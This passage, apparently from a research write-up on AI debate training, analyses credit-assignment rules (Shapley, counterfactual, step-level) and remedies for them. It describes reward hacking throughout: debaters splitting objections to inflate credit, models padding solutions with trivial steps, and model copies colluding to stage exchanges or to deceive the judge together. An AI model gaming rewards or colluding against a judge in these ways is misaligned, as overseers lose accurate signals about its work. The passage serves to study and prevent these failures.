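The initial harm of −0.15 now requires three moves (the opening and both halves), and the later gain of 0.45 requires four. Each half therefore receives −0.05 + 0.1125 = 0.0625, and Bob's Shapley credit rises from 0.075 to 0.125. With $k$ pieces that are all necessary, his total is

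$$k\left(\frac{0.45}{k+2}-\frac{0.15}{k+1}\right)$$

This is about 0.24 for ten pieces and approaches 0.30 as $k$ grows. The increase comes out of Alice's share, so she has a reason to split her reply too. The judge would have to read a longer debate with no more information.

Counterfactual credit is easier to exploit this way. Removing either half stops the reply, so each half earns the full 0.30, and ten necessary pieces would earn 3.00 in total. Verdict-only reward doesn't change, because there is still only one verdict.

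The same problem arises when people sell training data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each has a Shapley value of one half. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are needed, each account gets a third, so that provider gets two thirds. So no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by opening more accounts.

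Splitting doesn't always help, though. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes voting games in which a player gains by splitting into two identities and loses by splitting into five. As an example of a loss, suppose two players have five votes each and six are needed to win, so each has half the power. If one splits into five players with one vote each, the other needs only one of them to win, and the five players' combined power falls to one sixth. Similarly, Bob gains credit by dividing his objection into parts that depend on each other, but if he makes two versions of it and either would draw out the reply, his total Shapley credit falls from 0.075 to 0.025.

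Marking each step encourages a different kind of splitting. The first half of Bob's objection is true and the second is false, so his score rises from −1 to 0. Adding another true remark, such as that an empty list has no first item, raises it to 1. He could then let the judge draw the conclusion, so that everything he said was true.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report similar behavior in *ScalePRM*. In one experiment, 40% of the reward for a mathematics solution was the share of its steps that a scorer marked correct, and the models learned to break simple operations into needless sub-steps. A solution with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75 on that component, and adding sixteen trivial correct steps raises the score to 0.95 without fixing the wrong step. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Without a safeguard, the models put whole solutions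 into a single step.

Small technical choices can cause the same collapse. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that subtracting the average step reward of other solutions penalised solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote one enormous step. A designer might try to fix the size of steps in advance. Kenton and colleagues tried this with numbered steps and length limits when training Alice without a critic, but accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took attention away from the mathematics.

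### Cooperation between copies

Alice and Bob are often the same model with different instructions, but constant-sum reward gives them no common interest, since their rewards total 1 whatever they do. Training also rewards each turn according to its own side's result, so the shared model learns to argue hard in both roles.

Under counterfactual credit, Alice and Bob can earn more together by delaying an explanation. If Alice explains the guard clause at once, they earn a total of 0.40. If she holds the explanation back and Bob makes his false objection, they earn 1.15, even though the judge ends up with the same belief. Alice's waiting and Bob's objecting each increase the credit the other earns, so training can strengthen both habits separately, without an agreement or a secret signal. Shared weights probably speed this up, because the model playing Bob has learned from playing Alice what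 its openings tend to leave out.

Rahman and colleagues saw copies of a model drift into agreement when they rewarded it for matching the most common answer among 16 of its own solutions. Training went well at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The samples could agree without communicating because they came from the same weights.

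The Shapley value protects against this kind of padding because its credits always add up to the judge's gain. Alice and Bob can increase their joint reward only by leaving the judge better informed, provided the gain is measured against an answer key. Without one, a designer might measure the gain by how far the judge's confidence in Alice rises, and the debaters could then earn credit by deceiving the judge together. If Alice is wrong, Bob can raise an objection that she can bluff her way past, and both earn credit when the judge's confidence in her rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

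Using a separate critic would make cooperation harder. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic. Training two models would avoid that problem and the risk that the two roles interfere with each other's learning, but it would double the memory needed for the weights.

### Why fair credit can reward the worse choice

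With the original figure of 0.85 for a full opening, the Shapley value led Alice to explain at once, even though waiting would have left the judge better informed. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable for a broad class of rules.

Their setting is intellectual work that someone could produce in several ways. A programmer can use another person's library or write the code from scratch, and a mathematician can choose among proofs. The players are $N = \{0, 1, \dots, n\}$. Player 0 is the creator, who picks one option $r$ from a set $X$. The number $v(S,x)$ is the value that the contributions of group $S$ would create under option $x$. It is never negative, it is zero for the empty group, and adding people never lowers it. A credit rule $\phi$ gives each player $i$ a non-negative credit $\phi_i(v,r)$. There are three fairness axioms:

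- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value produced, so $\sum_i \phi_i(v,r) = v(N,r)$.
- Nullity: if $v(S\cup\{i\},x) = v(S,x)$ for every group $S$ and every option $x$, then $\phi_i(v,r)=0$. Someone who would add nothing under any option gets nothing.
- Submodularity: $\phi(v\vee w,r)+\phi(v\wedge w,r)\le\phi(v,r)+\phi(w,r)$, where $v\vee w$ takes the larger of two value functions at each point and $v\wedge w$ the smaller. Overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit for being considered together.

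The additivity axiom behind the Shapley value is a special case of submodularity, since $v\vee w$ and $v\wedge w$ always sum to $v+w$.

A rule is incentive compatible if every option that maximises the creator's credit also maximises total value:

$$\arg\max_{r}\phi_0(v,r)\subseteq\arg\max_{r}v(N,r)$$

This has to hold whenever the creator could add something under at least one option. The theorem is that with two or more options, no rule satisfies this condition and all three axioms.

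The first half of the proof shows that credit can't depend on the options the creator rejected. Let $v_r$ equal $v$ for the chosen option and zero for all the others, and let $u=v-v_r$ be the remainder. The remainder has no value under the chosen option, so by efficiency its credits sum to zero, and since none is negative, each is zero. At any point, at least one of the two functions is zero, so their larger value is $v$ and their smaller value is 0. Submodularity then gives

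$$\phi_i(v,r)\le\phi_i(v_r,r)+\phi_i(u,r)-\phi_i(0,r)$$

The last two terms are both zero, since efficiency also leaves no credit to share out when no option has any value. So nobody's credit under $v$ exceeds their credit under $v_r$. But both sets of credits add up to $v(N,r)$, so the two sets must be equal.

The second half is an example in which the creator can either write her own version, worth a tiny amount $\delta$, or use a library, worth 1. Only she contributes to her version, and only the library's author contributes to the library. Credit that only divides up what the chosen option produced can't reward her for leaving the work to the library's author. She gets 0 if she uses the library and all of $\delta$ if she writes her own version, so she chooses the worse option, however small $\delta$ is.

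Giving up submodularity provides a way out. Let $A(v)$ be the set of players who could add something under at least one option, and divide the value equally among them:

$$\phi_i(v,r)=\frac{v(N,r)}{|A(v)|}\quad\text{for } i\in A(v)$$

Everyone else gets zero. In the example, the creator gets one half for using the library and $\delta/2$ for writing her own version, so she uses the library. The number of people sharing the credit doesn't depend on her choice, so she always gets more credit for producing more value. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to citations and acknowledgments, which name relevant earlier work without giving it numerical weights. The drawback is that the library's author gets half the credit even for a version that didn't use the library.

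Debate breaks two of the proof's assumptions, since Bob's objection can lower the judge's accuracy and credits can be negative. With negative credits, a total of zero could combine one player's gain with another's loss, so the first half of the proof fails in general. The library example still holds because nullity can replace non-negativity there. In that example, a player can use the library or create her own version. Everyone else is null in the value of her version and gets no credit for it, so when she uses the library and her version produces nothing, her credit for it must be zero too. She is also null in the value of the library. Submodularity then limits her credit for using the library to zero and the library author's to 1, and since the two must total 1, she gets exactly zero. The same steps give her $\delta$ for creating her own version. Allowing negative credit therefore doesn't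 fix the problem for a rule that satisfies the three axioms.

Efficiency is easier to give up, because debate rewards don't come out of a budget. Verdict-only reward and counterfactual credit both lack it, so the theorem applies to neither. But dropping efficiency isn't enough. If counterfactual credit is calculated by removing the creator and keeping the option she chose, she still gets 0 for the library and $\delta$ for her own version. Counterfactual credit leads her to choose the library only if it compares her two choices, which makes the library worth $1-\delta$ to her. In debate, this means comparing Alice's full opening with the opening she would otherwise have given, rather than with no opening.

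The theorem also allows fair rules to work well in many debates, since it guarantees only that some case goes wrong. When a full opening reaches 0.90, for example, the Shapley value does lead Alice to explain at once. The model also assumes that one person chooses while everyone else's contribution stays fixed, whereas Bob responds to what Alice does. The way out would give each debater half of the judge's gain if both could make a difference, which amounts to a shared reward.

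### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to penalize Bob for each objection. Under Shapley credit, a penalty above 0.05 per piece would stop him from splitting his objection in two. Burnat and Davidson likewise find that any fixed cost per account limits how many accounts a seller will split into, because each new account adds less than the one before. Under counterfactual credit, every necessary piece adds another 0.30, so a penalty large enough to prevent splitting would also prevent the original objection. A flat penalty also deters useful objections before false ones. At 0.20, Bob would stop exposing wrong answers, which earns him 0.15, but keep making false objections, which earns him 0.30.

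A charge works better with verdict-only reward. With a charge of 0.05, Bob objects only if Alice's chance of answering well is below about 0.22, instead of one third, so he bluffs less often but also keeps quiet about some real errors. The word-limit penalty that kept critics from overwhelming the judge was a charge of this sort, and it made some valid objections harder to explain.

A designer could instead credit Bob only when the judge needed Alice's reply. This would exclude objections that Alice's opening had already answered, but Alice could create a need for a reply by leaving something out of her opening. The need for a reply is also hard to measure. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals to untrained critics neither raised nor lowered the judge's accuracy on average, so the correct credit for most objections might be close to zero. Suppose the designer compares two averages of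 eight votes from an evenly divided judge. Chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.25. If Bob gains credit for positive differences and loses none for negative ones, he gets about 0.10 per objection on average even when no reply makes any difference. The rule should therefore subtract credit for negative differences.

Giving credit to debaters instead of moves removes the reward for splitting, because Bob's objection counts once however he divides it. It also stops Alice from being credited twice. But her counterfactual credit is 0.40 whether she explains at once or waits, so she still has no reason to prefer explaining at once, and the pair still earns 0.70 by staging the exchange, compared with 0.40 if she explains at once. The Shapley value for debaters fixes both problems, since Alice gets 0.40 for explaining at once and 0.25 for waiting, and the total is 0.40 either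 way. If she explains at once, Bob can earn little or nothing from his false objection.

This remedy requires knowing who owns each move. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, providers who copied their data across accounts received 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley credit. Grouping similar data reduced this to 0.96. Providers who split their data without copying it still received about 1.6 times the honest payment unless the system knew which accounts belonged together. A debate between Alice and Bob has no hidden accounts. With several critics, ownership is less clear, because copies of one model might count as one critic or as several. If the same model also plays Alice, every move has the same owner, so there is no credit to divide.

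Another approach adds a separate reward for accuracy, as in two-stage critic training. Bob would state whether Alice's answer is right and be rewarded for being correct, on top of any credit for the reply he draws out. The two rewards shouldn't be independent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an agent whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it could collect side rewards without getting answers right. It recommends giving side rewards only when the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues use the same condition for critics that choose between two responses. A critic gets nothing for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus an extra amount if the choice is right and the critique is sound.

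Suppose Bob earns 0.20 for a correct verdict, and gets credit for Alice's reply only if his verdict is correct. Agreeing with Alice earns 0.20. Agreeing but asking what happens on an empty list earns 0.50, because the reply adds 0.30. Falsely claiming that the function fails earns nothing, even if Alice's answer informs the judge. This rule separates the honest question from the false objection, which no choice of baseline could do. If Bob got credit for the reply regardless of his verdict, the false objection would earn 0.30, more than simply agreeing.

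The condition isn't a complete defence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded critics for covering as many of a human critic's points as possible, the critics produced far too many criticisms. A measure that also counted precision worked better, but in longer runs the critics learned to repeat identical criticisms, and their choices became less accurate. The remedy also needs an answer key, and it doesn't stop Alice from leaving out the guard clause so that Bob can ask about it.

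The most cautious option is to train on the verdict alone and calculate credit only for analysis. Researchers could replay a sample of debates to see which objections drew out useful replies, whether Alice's openings were becoming less thorough, and whether a rebuttal turn was worth including. The debaters would have no direct reason to manipulate these credit scores, but a weaker incentive would return if developers used the scores to choose among training runs or debate formats. Bob would also get no reward for a mistaken objection that drew out a useful reply, so he still wouldn't challenge a right answer when he expected Alice to defend it.
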